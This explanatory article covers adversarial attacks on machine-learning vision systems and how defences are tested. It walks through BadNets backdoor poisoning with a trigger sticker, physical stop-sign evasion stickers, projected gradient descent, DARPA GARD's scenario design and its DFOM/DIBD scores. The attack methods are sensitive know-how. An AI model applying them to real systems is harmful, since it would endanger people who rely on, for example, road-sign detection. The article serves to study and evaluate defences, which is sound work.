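# Scenario-based testing of defences against adversarial attacks

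## Attacks, defences and threat models

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning system fail by altering its inputs or corrupting its training data. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on image recognition, speech recognition, spam filters and malware detectors, and have proposed many defences. Scenario-based testing measures how well a defence works in a specified situation. The tester defines the task, the sensor, the point at which the attacker intervenes, and the knowledge and resources of both attacker and defender, then compares the system's performance with and without the defence.

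A car might use a system that finds and labels road signs in pictures from its camera. The system relies on a model, a program with many adjustable parameters. Developers collect photographs, label the signs in them, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the correct labels. The model may be a classifier, which labels a picture cropped to a single sign, or a detector, which has the harder job of locating and labelling each sign in a whole street scene. An attacker can interfere with the training photographs, the physical sign at the roadside, or the digital image on its way from the camera to the model.

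### Corrupting the training data

In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the data from which a model learns. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, did this to a road-sign detector. They used Faster R-CNN, a leading detector design at the time, and a public set of 8,612 images of American stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They copied some of the stop-sign images, superimposed a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on each sign, and changed the copies' labels to "speed limit". After training on this data, the detector averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary photographs, against 90.0% for one trained on unaltered data. It labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs.

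Such hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the pattern that activates it is the trigger. A developer's usual validation does not reveal the backdoor, because the photographs held back for it are all clean. However, a backdoor can reduce accuracy on one class of clean images by much more than the average suggests. When Gu and colleagues used a small picture of a bomb as the trigger, average accuracy on clean images fell by about three percentage points, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A developer who had a model trained only on clean data for comparison might well have noticed that drop. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that the attack can work on a physical sign, but a test on one sign does not measure how often it succeeds.

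The attacker Gu and colleagues imagined in that experiment was an outside contractor who trains the model and may change anything about the process, as long as the result passes the customer's accuracy check. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, distinguishes this from the case where developers train the model themselves on data gathered from outside, so that the attacker controls only a fraction of the examples. The attacker may not control the labels either. If people check every label, the attacker has to use a clean-label attack, which changes the images so slightly that the original labels still look right.

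A poisoning attack can work without a trigger, either by degrading the model's performance on all inputs or by making it fail on a few specific images that are unaltered at test time.

### Altering the sign

An inference-time attack, or evasion attack, alters a model's input without changing the trained model. In a well-known example, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign so that a classifier would label it "Speed Limit 45" (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017).

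Physical attacks face difficulties that digital ones avoid. A camera may miss a tiny change, printers cannot reproduce every colour, and the sign's apparent size and angle shift as the car approaches. Eykholt and colleagues therefore searched for a single pattern that worked on average over many views of the sign, both simulated and photographed from different distances and angles. A mask confined the pattern to patches resembling graffiti, and a penalty in the optimisation discouraged unprintable colours. The stickers produced the chosen wrong label in 100% of laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. Later work often uses an adversarial patch, a visible, bounded and usually printable pattern optimised to make a vision model err.

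The US defence research agency DARPA was probably referring to this experiment when it claimed, in its announcement *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), that a stop sign had tricked a self-driving car's software. The claim overstates the result, because Eykholt and colleagues attacked classifiers they had built themselves, not a car's driving system.

The difference matters because a detector examines many overlapping regions of the scene at different scales, and the attack has to succeed in all the relevant ones. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) found that the physical attacks it tested did not fool standard detectors. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) then extended the sticker method, and the YOLO v2 detector missed the stop sign in over 85% of laboratory frames. Outdoors, it missed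 the sign in 72.5% of frames when a printed poster covered the sign and in 63.5% with stickers. Fooling a detector does not necessarily fool the car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial systems commonly remember a sign once they have detected it, so an attacker who wants to hide one must succeed at every moment that could trigger the memory.

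### What the attacker wants, knows and can spend

A threat model is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, powers and limits. Without one, evaluators cannot say definitively whether a defence works.

A targeted attack tries to cause a particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer and is generally easier. In research on poisoning, however, "targeted" usually describes an attack aimed at particular images, whatever wrong label results. Cinà and colleagues distinguish the two meanings by classifying separately which inputs the attacker wants to affect and which errors the attacker wants to cause.

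Attackers' knowledge of the model varies widely. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, which may be confidence scores or bare labels. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. A transfer attack requires neither the parameters nor any queries. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, attacks it, and uses the result on the target. This often works because separately trained models tend to make similar mistakes. Many authors count transfer as a kind of black-box attack, so two papers that both report "black-box robustness" may be based on quite different tests.

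Testers use white-box attacks as a worst case, although few real attackers have a car maker's model parameters. Eykholt and colleagues add that an attacker could reverse engineer a close approximation of a vehicle's model. An attacker who also knows the defence can design an adaptive attack, which is made to defeat that specific defence.

The attack budget sets the limits. For stickers it might be the area covered, for poisoning the number of corrupted examples, for a black-box attack the number of queries. For digital images researchers usually bound the size of the change with an $L_p$ norm. Write the change as $\delta$, a list of numbers $\delta_i$ giving the amount added to each pixel value. Then

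$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=2$ this is straight-line distance. As $p$ goes to infinity it becomes the largest change to any single value, so an $L_\infty$ budget of 8 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The so-called $L_0$ budget limits how many values can change at all. These norms roughly approximate what a person would notice. A sticker on a stop sign exceeds any small $L_\infty$ budget, but a driver can still clearly read the sign, so a defence tuned to small pixel changes may offer little protection against stickers.

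### Projected gradient descent

Suppose now that the attacker can change the image after the camera has taken it and has white-box access. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack for this setting. It repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

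Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ the altered image after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $L$ the loss and $S$ the set of changes the budget permits. Each update goes as follows.

1. Compute the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which gives, for each pixel value, how the loss would respond to a small increase. Training uses the same calculus to adjust the parameters; the attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the picture.
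2. Keep only the sign of each entry, so that every value moves by the same amount, up or down.
3. Take a step of size $\alpha$ in that direction, which raises the loss and makes the correct answer less likely.
4. Project back with $\Pi$. Any value that has strayed outside the budget returns to the nearest permitted one.

With a budget of 8 and steps of 2, a pixel value that starts at 100 might go to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and the projection would then keep it from going higher. In practice the attacker starts from a random point inside the budget and may restart several times from other points. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step the size of the whole budget. The word "descent" in projected gradient descent is confusing because the loss goes up. Mądry and colleagues treat the procedure as descent on the negative of the loss, while an attacker who wants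 a particular wrong label does lower the loss measured against that label.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training answers PGD by putting the attack inside the training process. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the permitted change to a given image that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the defender chooses parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average over images drawn from the data distribution $D$. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each batch of training images, keeps the correct labels, and updates the parameters on the altered images. The model thus learns to label a stop sign correctly even after the most damaging changes that PGD could find.

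If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss close to zero for every image, no permitted change could fool the model on those images. Nobody can compute the exact maximum for large networks, so PGD approximates it. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. The evidence supports the conjecture but does not prove it, and it concerns only the kind of change in $S$.

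Training with a weak inner attack can leave a network vulnerable to stronger ones. Networks trained only on FGSM images with a large budget learned to handle those images but had no robustness to PGD. Training with a strong attack takes more computation and can reduce accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy on clean images was 95.2% after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training, which required seven PGD steps before each training image was used.

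Adversarial training belongs to one of five broad families of defence:

- Input cleaning transforms each image before it reaches the model, for instance by blurring or compressing it, to destroy the attacker's changes.
- Robust training changes how the model learns so that attacks do less damage.
- Data filtering removes suspicious examples from the training set.
- Detection flags inputs that look manipulated, or finished models that seem to contain a backdoor.
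- Certification supplies a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the output.

None of these defences is a general remedy. Vassilev and colleagues note that filtering works better when the attacker has poisoned a large share of the data than when the poisoning is sparse and stealthy. They also note that detecting adversarial inputs is, in theory, as hard as classifying them correctly.

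### The NIST taxonomy

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is the closest thing the field has to an official vocabulary. It dates from March 2025, and the OECD's catalogue of AI policies still listed that edition in May 2026 (*Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2026). It separates predictive systems, such as sign detectors, from generative ones, such as chatbots, and sorts attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Attackers of predictive systems aim to violate integrity (the system gives the wrong answers the attacker wants), availability (the system becomes useless to its owners) or privacy (the attacker extracts information about the model or its data). For generative systems the taxonomy adds misuse, where the attacker gets round the owner's restrictions on how the system is used.

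| Attack on the road-sign system | What the attacker controls | NIST class | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled stop signs with a yellow square | Training data, and later the sign | Backdoor poisoning | Integrity |
| Wrong labels throughout the training set | Training data and labels | Data poisoning | Availability |
| Stickers on a roadside sign | Input at the time of use | Evasion, physically realisable | Integrity |
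| PGD on the camera image | Input, with full knowledge of the model | White-box evasion | Integrity |
| Repeated trial images sent to the model | Input, with query access only | Black-box evasion | Integrity |

Unlike the other attacks, the backdoor requires the attacker to act twice, once during training and again when putting the trigger on the sign. The taxonomy also has a "gray-box" category for partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's design but not its parameters. It counts adaptive attacks as white-box attacks and has no separate category for them, so a paper can truthfully report a white-box test in which the attack ignored the defence.

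### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model against several attacks, all with the same $L_\infty$ budget of 8. Its accuracy was 87.3% with no attack, 86.0% against PGD images transferred from a normally trained copy of the network, and 64.2% against images transferred from a second adversarially trained copy. Under white-box attacks, its accuracy was 56.1% with FGSM, 50.0% with seven-step PGD, and 45.8% with twenty-step PGD.

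All of these figures are accurate, and a developer could publish only the 86.0% without lying. They differ because the attacker's knowledge and effort changed between tests, while the model and the permitted size of the alteration stayed the same. Even the 45.8% is only an upper limit on the model's true robustness, because the failure of one attack doesn't show that a better one would fail. A different attack budget, such as one that allows a sticker, would need a new test.

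Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that did well against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones, and of results that cannot be compared because each paper makes its own assumptions. They want those who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, but acknowledge that this is slow, difficult and often not done. DARPA made a similar complaint in 2019 when it announced GARD, its programme on defences against deception, saying that existing defences protected against attacks their designers had specified in advance but remained vulnerable to others.

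## How a scenario-based test is specified and scored

DARPA's call for research proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), set out a 48-month programme with three objectives: a theory of what makes a machine-learning system defensible, general defences that follow from the theory, and a framework of scenarios for finding out which defence works best in a particular situation with the resources available.

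### GARD's design

DARPA listed eleven factors that a scenario could vary. Several describe the attack: whether it happens during training or at inference time, how much the attacker knows about the model, how much the attacker knows about the training data and the system's purpose, and whether the attacker alters a digital image or the scene in front of the camera. Others describe the system, including its sensors, its task and whether it uses a deep network. The rest are the limits on each side's computing power and time, whether the defence detects an attack instead of resisting it, whether it adapts to variations in the attack, and whether several attacks arrive at once.

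Some of these factors expose defences that work only under convenient assumptions. A transfer attack gets past a defence that only hides the model, because the attacker doesn't need to see the model. A sticker on a street sign gets past a defence that protects the image only after the camera has captured it. DARPA left ordinary random noise out of the programme, reasoning that an attacker can reliably produce inputs that noise would almost never produce.

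The agency divided the work between defence builders and testers, and no organisation could win contracts for both. The builders, including a team led by Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed theories and defences. The testers built a software testbed, programmed the attacks and supplied the baseline defences, which were standard existing defences for comparison with the new ones. A separate Government Evaluator devised the scenarios and ran the evaluations. In Open Source Initiative's *Episode 6*, a podcast interview, the programme's manager Bruce Draper said there were about 15 partners, with universities doing most of the work on defences and companies such as IBM, MITRE and Two Six Technologies doing most of the testing.

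This arrangement deals with a conflict of interest, because people who have spent a year on a defence have little reason to look hard for the attack that breaks it. The separation was only partial, since DARPA invited the builders to join the discussion of which scenarios to use and promised them ample notice before each evaluation.

DARPA also limited the programme to published attacks, including any that appeared while it was running. Testers could adapt a published attack to a scenario, such as by making it work in the physical world or with black-box access, but inventing new attacks was out of scope for the research teams. This rule makes tests easier to repeat and compare, but a new defence may be vulnerable to an attack that nobody had a reason to invent before the defence existed. A good score under GARD's rules therefore shows little beyond resistance to known methods.

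The difficulty was to rise over three phases, each with at least one test in the physical world. Phase 1, of 12 months, covered single sensors, meaning one camera or one source of sound. Phase 2, of 18 months, added multiple sensors of the same kind, black-box attackers, backdoors and combinations of attacks. Phase 3, also of 18 months, combined different kinds of sensor, such as camera and microphone, and allowed defences that adapt or actively collect more data. White-box attacks appear in the phase plan only in Phase 3, which is odd because academic testers usually start with them as the worst case. However, DARPA wrote elsewhere in the document that it expected the scenarios to span the full range of attacker knowledge.

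### The parts of a scenario

Two Six Technologies built the testbed, called Armory. A tester writes a configuration file that specifies the scenario, and Armory runs the evaluation from start to finish. According to the project's documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, all attacks and defences follow the format of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source library developed largely by IBM, so a tester can swap one for another without rewriting the rest. Draper described ART as a tool for developers of AI systems and Armory as a tool for the staff who test and evaluate them.

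Armory's *Scenarios* describes each test under the same headings. The example here is the scenario for detecting objects in a city street using both colour and depth images, which the developers last updated in October 2022.

| Field | Content in the street scenario |
|---|---|
| System | A detector that finds common objects in an urban environment |
| Data | Colour and depth images from CARLA, a driving simulator, each containing a green screen |
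| Attacker's objective | To degrade the detector's performance with an adversarial patch |
| Operating environment | "Physical-like" patch, prepared without time pressure |
| Attacker's capabilities | A patch of the size and shape of the green screen, altering both colour and depth |
| Metrics | Mean average precision, plus rates for four particular outcomes |
| Baseline attacks | Adversarial Patch and Robust DPatch |
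| Baseline defence | JPEG compression |

The attacker's objective determines what counts as a successful attack. In this scenario, any loss of performance counts. Another Armory scenario, DAPRICOT, uses photographs of real places containing green screens, and the attacker tries to make the detector report a chosen object where the patch is. A defence could do well in one test and badly in the other, and comparing the two scores would mean little.

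"Physical-like" describes a compromise between digital and physical testing. The data include lighting information for each scene, which Armory uses to draw the patch onto the green screen roughly as a printed one would look. Testers can therefore run every defence on the same scenes without printing anything. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) followed the set-up of GARD's seventh evaluation and pointed out that GARD had tested only patches added digitally to the images. They also found that the released dataset lacked essential metadata from the simulator. When they rendered patches inside CARLA, the detector's average precision fell from 43.3% to zero.

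The attack budget defines what the attacker can do. The green screen limits the patch's area but not its colours. In Armory's published street-level tests, the patch may also shift the depth readings by up to 3 metres. The attacker can therefore interfere with both sensors, which is a stronger assumption than in Armory's satellite scenario, where the attacker alters either the radar image or the optical one, but not both.

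The main metric is mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 for how well a detector finds and labels objects. The other four metrics help explain changes in mAP. The disappearance rate is the share of real objects that the detector misses, the misclassification rate is the share it finds but labels wrongly, and the true positive rate is the share it finds and labels correctly. Hallucinations are detections of objects that do not exist, counted per image.

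JPEG compression is a simple form of input cleaning that discards fine detail from an image. Armory's other image scenarios also use it, while the video scenarios use video compression and the speech scenarios use MP3 compression. In 2019, DARPA had given the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues as its example of a baseline. Adversarial training is a harder baseline to beat than compression, but it takes much more compute.

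For the street scenario, the developers do not say what the attacker knows about the model, although their image-classification scenario includes black-box, white-box and adaptive attacks. They also place no limit on the defence, so one that took a minute over every image would be admissible, even though a car's detector has to keep up with its camera. DARPA had promised scenarios with constraints on both attack and defence.

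### The two main scores

DARPA's scores combine four measurements of performance. Whatever the metric, the tester measures it under these conditions:

- $N$: no attack and no defence, which is the system's clean performance without protection.
- $P$: attack, but no defence.
- $M$: attack, with the new defence.
- $B$: attack, with the baseline defence.

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost performance that the new defence recovers:

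$$\mathrm{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P}$$

A defence that makes no difference scores 0, and one that restores performance to $N$ scores 1. A negative DFOM means the defence made performance worse.

The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) divides the same recovery by the recovery that the baseline achieves:

$$\mathrm{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

A DIBD of 2 means that the new defence recovers twice as much performance as the baseline. DARPA preferred this score for comparisons across scenarios. Some attacks are harder to resist than others, and dividing by the baseline's recovery against the same attack should in principle correct for the difference.

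The agency set a target for each score in each phase.

| Input | Phase 1: DFOM / DIBD | Phase 2: DFOM / DIBD | Phase 3: DFOM / DIBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 2 | above 0.95 / 3 |
| Sound | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 10 | above 0.95 / 100 |
| Video | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 10 | above 0.95 / 100 |

Even a perfect defence can meet the final DIBD targets only if the baseline defence is weak. DIBD is the new defence's DFOM divided by the baseline's DFOM. If no defence can do better than full recovery, the target for sound and video, a DIBD above 100, requires a baseline that recovers less than 1% of the loss. The target for images, a DIBD above 3, requires one that recovers less than a third. DARPA must have expected existing defences for sound and video to be nearly useless.

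### A worked example

Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* reports an mAP of $N = 0.90$ on the test images for the street-level detector that uses colour and depth. The Adversarial Patch attack lowers the mAP to $P = 0.50$, or to $B = 0.57$ with JPEG compression in place.

JPEG's own DFOM is

$$\frac{0.57-0.50}{0.90-0.50} = \frac{0.07}{0.40} = 0.175,$$

which means that compression recovers between a fifth and a sixth of what the patch destroyed. Its DIBD is 1 by definition.

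Suppose a new defence reaches an mAP of 0.70 under the attack. Its DFOM is $0.20/0.40 = 0.50$ and its DIBD is $0.20/0.07$, or about 2.9. It would meet both Phase 1 targets for images, only the DIBD target in Phase 2, and neither target in Phase 3. To reach a DFOM of 0.95, it would need an mAP of 0.88, almost the same as with no attack.

The DIBD of 2.9 is imprecise because Armory reports results to two decimal places. The baseline's recovery of 0.07 could be anything from 0.06 to 0.08, which puts the DIBD between 2.6 and 3.25 if $M$ is exactly 0.70. That range includes the Phase 3 target of 3, so rounding alone could determine whether the defence meets it.

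The choice of metric matters even more. Applying the DFOM formula to every metric that Armory reports for this test gives very different verdicts on the same use of JPEG compression:

| Metric | $N$ | $P$ | With JPEG under attack | DFOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| True positive rate | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Disappearance rate | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Hallucinations per image | 1.0 | 22.55 | 13.70 | 0.41 |
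| Misclassification rate | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The formula works unchanged for error rates because the numerator and denominator both switch sign. The perfect score in the last row means nothing, since the attack barely affected misclassification. The hallucination row is more informative, because the patch works mainly by making the detector report objects that aren't there. With JPEG compression, the detector still reports almost 14 of these per image, so the score of 41% overstates how much safer a driver would be.

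The test set had only 20 images. On 31 development images, with a slightly earlier version of Armory, the same attack and defence give values of 0.87, 0.66 and 0.76, and JPEG's DFOM is 0.48, compared with 0.175 on the test set. Both samples are far too small to establish how good the baseline is. DARPA had asked for image data on the scale of ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs.

### Where the scores mislead

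A defence can score well because the attack used to test it is weak. Armory's developers ran the other baseline attack, Robust DPatch, on the same 20 images and the same detector. It lowered mAP only from 0.90 to 0.81, and JPEG compression brought the score back to 0.89. Against this attack, JPEG's DFOM is about 0.89 instead of 0.175, which is above the Phase 2 target of 0.7. Robust DPatch was the weaker attack even though it ran for 2,000 iterations and Adversarial Patch ran for 1,000, so the number of iterations is a poor guide to an attack's strength.

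The weak attack has the opposite effect on DIBD. Because the baseline already recovers 89% of the loss, a perfect defence would have a DIBD of only about 1.1 and would miss even the Phase 1 target of 1.3. An evaluator who saw both scores might conclude that the defence was excellent or that it was hardly an improvement, but could not tell from either score how it copes with the stronger patch.

One remedy is to score a defence over a range of attack budgets. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) proposes a Defense Optimality Index that does this. A group of attacks searches for the smallest change that fools each model on each image, and the sizes of these changes give a curve of how quickly the model fails as the budget grows. The index compares the area under that curve with the area for a hypothetical model that is as robust on each image as the pool's best model for that image. The index doesn't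 depend on a single budget, but it still depends on which attacks and models are in the pool, as DIBD depends on the choice of baseline.

DIBD is undefined when the baseline recovers nothing. In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, Masked PGD, a version of projected gradient descent confined to the patch, makes the detector report the attacker's chosen object in 99% of cases, both with and without JPEG compression. Since $B - P = 0$, calculating DIBD would require division by zero, so even a defence that cut the attacker's success to 10% would have no score. Switching metrics can avoid the problem, because JPEG compression does reduce the mAP for the attacker's target from 1.00 to 0.91 for medium and large patches. However, the tester would then be choosing the metric because it produces a score.

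A baseline defence can even make an attack more effective. In Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*, the system turns speech into text and is scored by word error rate, which is the number of inserted, deleted and substituted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. An untargeted PGD attack on a single audio channel, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, raises the error rate from 0.10 to 0.46. With MP3 compression as the baseline defence, the error rate reaches 0.53.

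DIBD can rank a harmful defence above a helpful one. For example, one hypothetical defence lowers the error under attack from 0.46 to 0.30, and another raises it to 0.60. The first has a DIBD of $(0.30-0.46)/(0.53-0.46)$, or about −2.3, and the second has a DIBD of 2. DARPA's stated rule was that a defence with a DIBD greater than 1 outperforms the baseline, so the harmful defence would count as an improvement on it. DFOM ranks the two correctly, with about 0.44 for the helpful defence and −0.39 for the harmful one. DIBD therefore makes sense only after a tester has checked that the baseline recovers a worthwhile amount of the performance lost to the attack.

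DFOM can also involve division by zero, which happens when an attack has no effect. In the same speech tests, the Kenansville attack left the error rate at 0.10 at its smallest budget, so there was no loss to recover and DFOM could not be calculated.

Some tests have no baseline result. When the street detector has only colour images, Adversarial Patch cuts mAP from 0.79 to 0.38, a greater loss than with depth included, but Armory gives no result with JPEG compression for this case. The developers explain that their JPEG code is not fully differentiable in PyTorch, the software framework, which implies that the attack normally calculates its gradients through the defence as well as the model. Calculating them this way is good practice, but without the JPEG result, DIBD is unavailable for the stronger of the two attacks.

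*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) compares defences by the plain difference $M - P$, which it calls "defense accuracy improvement" and which avoids the problems with denominators. The reader then has to judge how much improvement was possible, and the paper offers some rules of thumb. If the undefended model already classifies 99% of attacked images correctly, an improvement of zero is acceptable. At 85%, a gain of 10 percentage points may be good, and at 40%, a defence ought to add at least 25. If clean accuracy is taken as 100%, those gains of 10 and 25 points correspond to DFOMs of 0.67 and 0.42. DFOM combines this judgement into one number, but doesn't show whether the attack reduced accuracy by 40 points or one.

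### The cost on clean inputs

None of the four measurements covers how the defended system performs when it is not under attack, which is nearly all the time for most systems. For example, *PASA-KV* (2026) tests adversarial-patch attacks on models that choose actions from what they see, and scores a defence called Guard by the same fraction as DFOM. Without an attack or a defence, the model completed 93.5% of its tasks. The patches reduced this to 1.3%. Applying Guard to 30 layers of the model raised the success rate under attack to 49.7%, a recovery of 52% of the loss.

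With the same defence and no attack, the model completed only 53.0% of its tasks. The patches now did very little extra damage, but the defence itself had already caused most of the damage an attacker would want. Guard did far less harm when it protected only five chosen layers. Clean success stayed at 93.5%, and recovery rose to 93.5%. These patches were fixed in advance, so the result does not cover an attacker who redesigns the patch to get around Guard.

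Armory reports clean performance with the defence switched on. In the street scenario, JPEG compression lowers clean mAP by only 0.01. In a companion scenario with colour images taken from overhead, JPEG compression is the baseline defence and does worse than no defence, lowering mAP from 0.65 to 0.59 on clean images and from 0.43 to 0.40 under Robust DPatch.

### Two doubtful passages in the announcement

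DARPA defined several simpler quantities alongside the two main scores. It called $N - M$ the "net defense effectiveness" and said that it represents the restoration of accuracy by a defence after an attack. This cannot be right. $N - M$ is the part of the loss that remains once the defence has done its work. In the worked example, JPEG compression leaves a gap of $0.90 - 0.57 = 0.33$, and the better hypothetical defence leaves one of 0.20. A perfect defence leaves zero. The amount restored is $M - P$, and the two parts add up to the whole loss:

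$$N - P = (N - M) + (M - P)$$

*BUZz* (2019), a paper that proposes a defence for image classifiers, uses effectively the same quantity and correctly reads it as the drop in accuracy from an undefended system that is not under attack to a defended system that is. If the drop is as large as it would have been without the defence, the defence has achieved nothing. DARPA warned that a weak attack and a weak defence could be used to game $N - M$. This warning makes sense if small values are good, as in *BUZz*, because a weak attack makes the gap small whatever the defence does, but it does not fit the word "restoration", which suggests that large values are good.

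The other difficulty is a rule about statistical variation. DFOM and DIBD change with the sample of inputs, so DARPA sensibly asked for histograms as well as single values. It also required the targets to be "in the 90th percentile" of the values from random samples. Read literally, the 90th percentile is the value that only the best tenth of samples exceed.

Suppose that ten samples give DFOMs of 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.25, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40. The average is 0.22, and only two of the ten exceed the Phase 1 target of 0.3, but the 90th percentile is about 0.35, so the defence passes. DARPA may instead have meant that 90% of samples should exceed the target, a demanding test that this defence would fail badly. The wording allows either reading, and the choice between them can change whether a defence passes.

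The samples also have to be fairly large. A classifier is either right or wrong on a single image, so $N - P$ is usually 0 or 1 and DFOM is often undefined. Small batches have a milder version of this problem, because a few images can by chance make the denominator very small and the score very large.

### Cost, time, energy and kinds of error

DARPA regarded robustness as a problem with several objectives and asked for further measures next to the main scores:

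- The attack's requirements, such as white-box access, the number of queries or the number of poisoned examples.
- The errors of any component that detects attacks: false alarms (Type I), missed attacks (Type II) and a third type connected with targeted attacks, which the agency did not define closely.
- The computation, time, access and knowledge that the defence needs in operation, with real-time protection assessed separately from offline protection.
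- The same costs for training and preparing the defence.
- Computational effort, both as a theoretical number of operations in the best, average and worst case and as hours on standard processors.
- Energy consumption, which matters for small or battery-powered devices.

A scenario could give these measures different weights, for example by penalising missed attacks more than false alarms. DARPA recognised that a defence might exceed its accuracy target and still be impractical because it needed too much computing. But the table of targets contains only DFOM and DIBD, with no limit on time or energy and no rule for choosing between a defence with a DFOM of 0.7 that doubles the computing needed and one with a DFOM of 0.6 that adds almost none.

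Armory's documentation lists computational cost as a primary metric only for image classification and speaker identification, and does not list energy as a primary metric for any scenario. All the inference-time scenarios assume that the attack need not happen in real time. This is realistic for a printed patch, which an attacker can prepare in advance, but less realistic for interference with live speech.

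### What became of GARD

In December 2021, DARPA released the programme's tools to the public (DARPA, 2021). The main ones were Armory and ART, which had begun outside GARD. The release also included APRICOT, a dataset for testing physical patches, and a set of deliberately imperfect defences from Google Research. These "test dummies" represent common ideas that researchers already know how to break, and people can practise on them before evaluating their own defences. Draper compared the approach to cryptography, where openness to attack has made systems better.

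Some of the tools and defences then went to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the US armed forces. Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office responsible for GARD, confirmed this in a March 2024 interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024)). According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, the Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD for the 2024 fiscal year and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. A later DARPA programme, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), includes a dedicated team of attackers.

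Turek said that GARD had produced "state-of-the-art defenses", but he gave no scores. DARPA's programme page, *GARD*, lists the released tools but no results. No final DFOM or DIBD figures for GARD's defences appear to be public, although contractors' technical reports may contain some. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any defence reached a DFOM of 0.95, or whether DARPA kept those targets to the end. Armory's tables give $N$, $P$ and often $B$ for many attacks, but not $M$, the performance of the defences that the programme paid for. Draper told the Open Source Initiative that he did not think a single defence could stay perfect forever.

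Two Six Technologies has replaced the original testbed, now called GARD-Armory, with a simpler Python package. According to the new package's documentation, in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, the old code was archived in 2024 and will not be developed further. The new package runs a model on clean data, on attacked data and on attacked data with a defence, which yields $N$, $P$ and $M$ directly. The US Army and DARPA have both funded it. It covers fewer threats than GARD-Armory because it specialises in inference-time attacks, and its developers have only announced plans for poisoning. As of March 2026 its code had not changed for eight months, so anyone rerunning GARD's poisoning scenarios still has to use GARD-Armory.

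## Software tests of attacks on images

Armory's image scenarios run entirely in software. The tester computes an attack on stored images, edits their pixels and passes the result to the model. Researchers have tested far more defences this way than with printed patches or real cameras, mainly because it is cheaper.

### What a digital test controls

A digital test uses the same images for every defence, with the same patch in the same place, and anyone with the code can repeat it. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) leaves out physical attacks because print quality, lighting and camera angle affect the result and a digital benchmark cannot standardise them. These factors do not affect a digitally pasted patch, so printed patches need separate tests.

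Some digital attacks also lose much of their effect after small changes in software. Winter and colleagues tried AFOG, a recent attack, on a detector called DETR. The detector's mAP was 13% at the image size for which AFOG had computed its changes, but rose to 67% when they resized the attacked images to their original dimensions. An older attack, TOG, cut the mAP of one implementation of the YOLOv3 detector from 79% to 2%, but cut that of another only from 76% to 59%. Test results therefore depend on the exact image size and model implementation, and may not carry over to a slightly different system.

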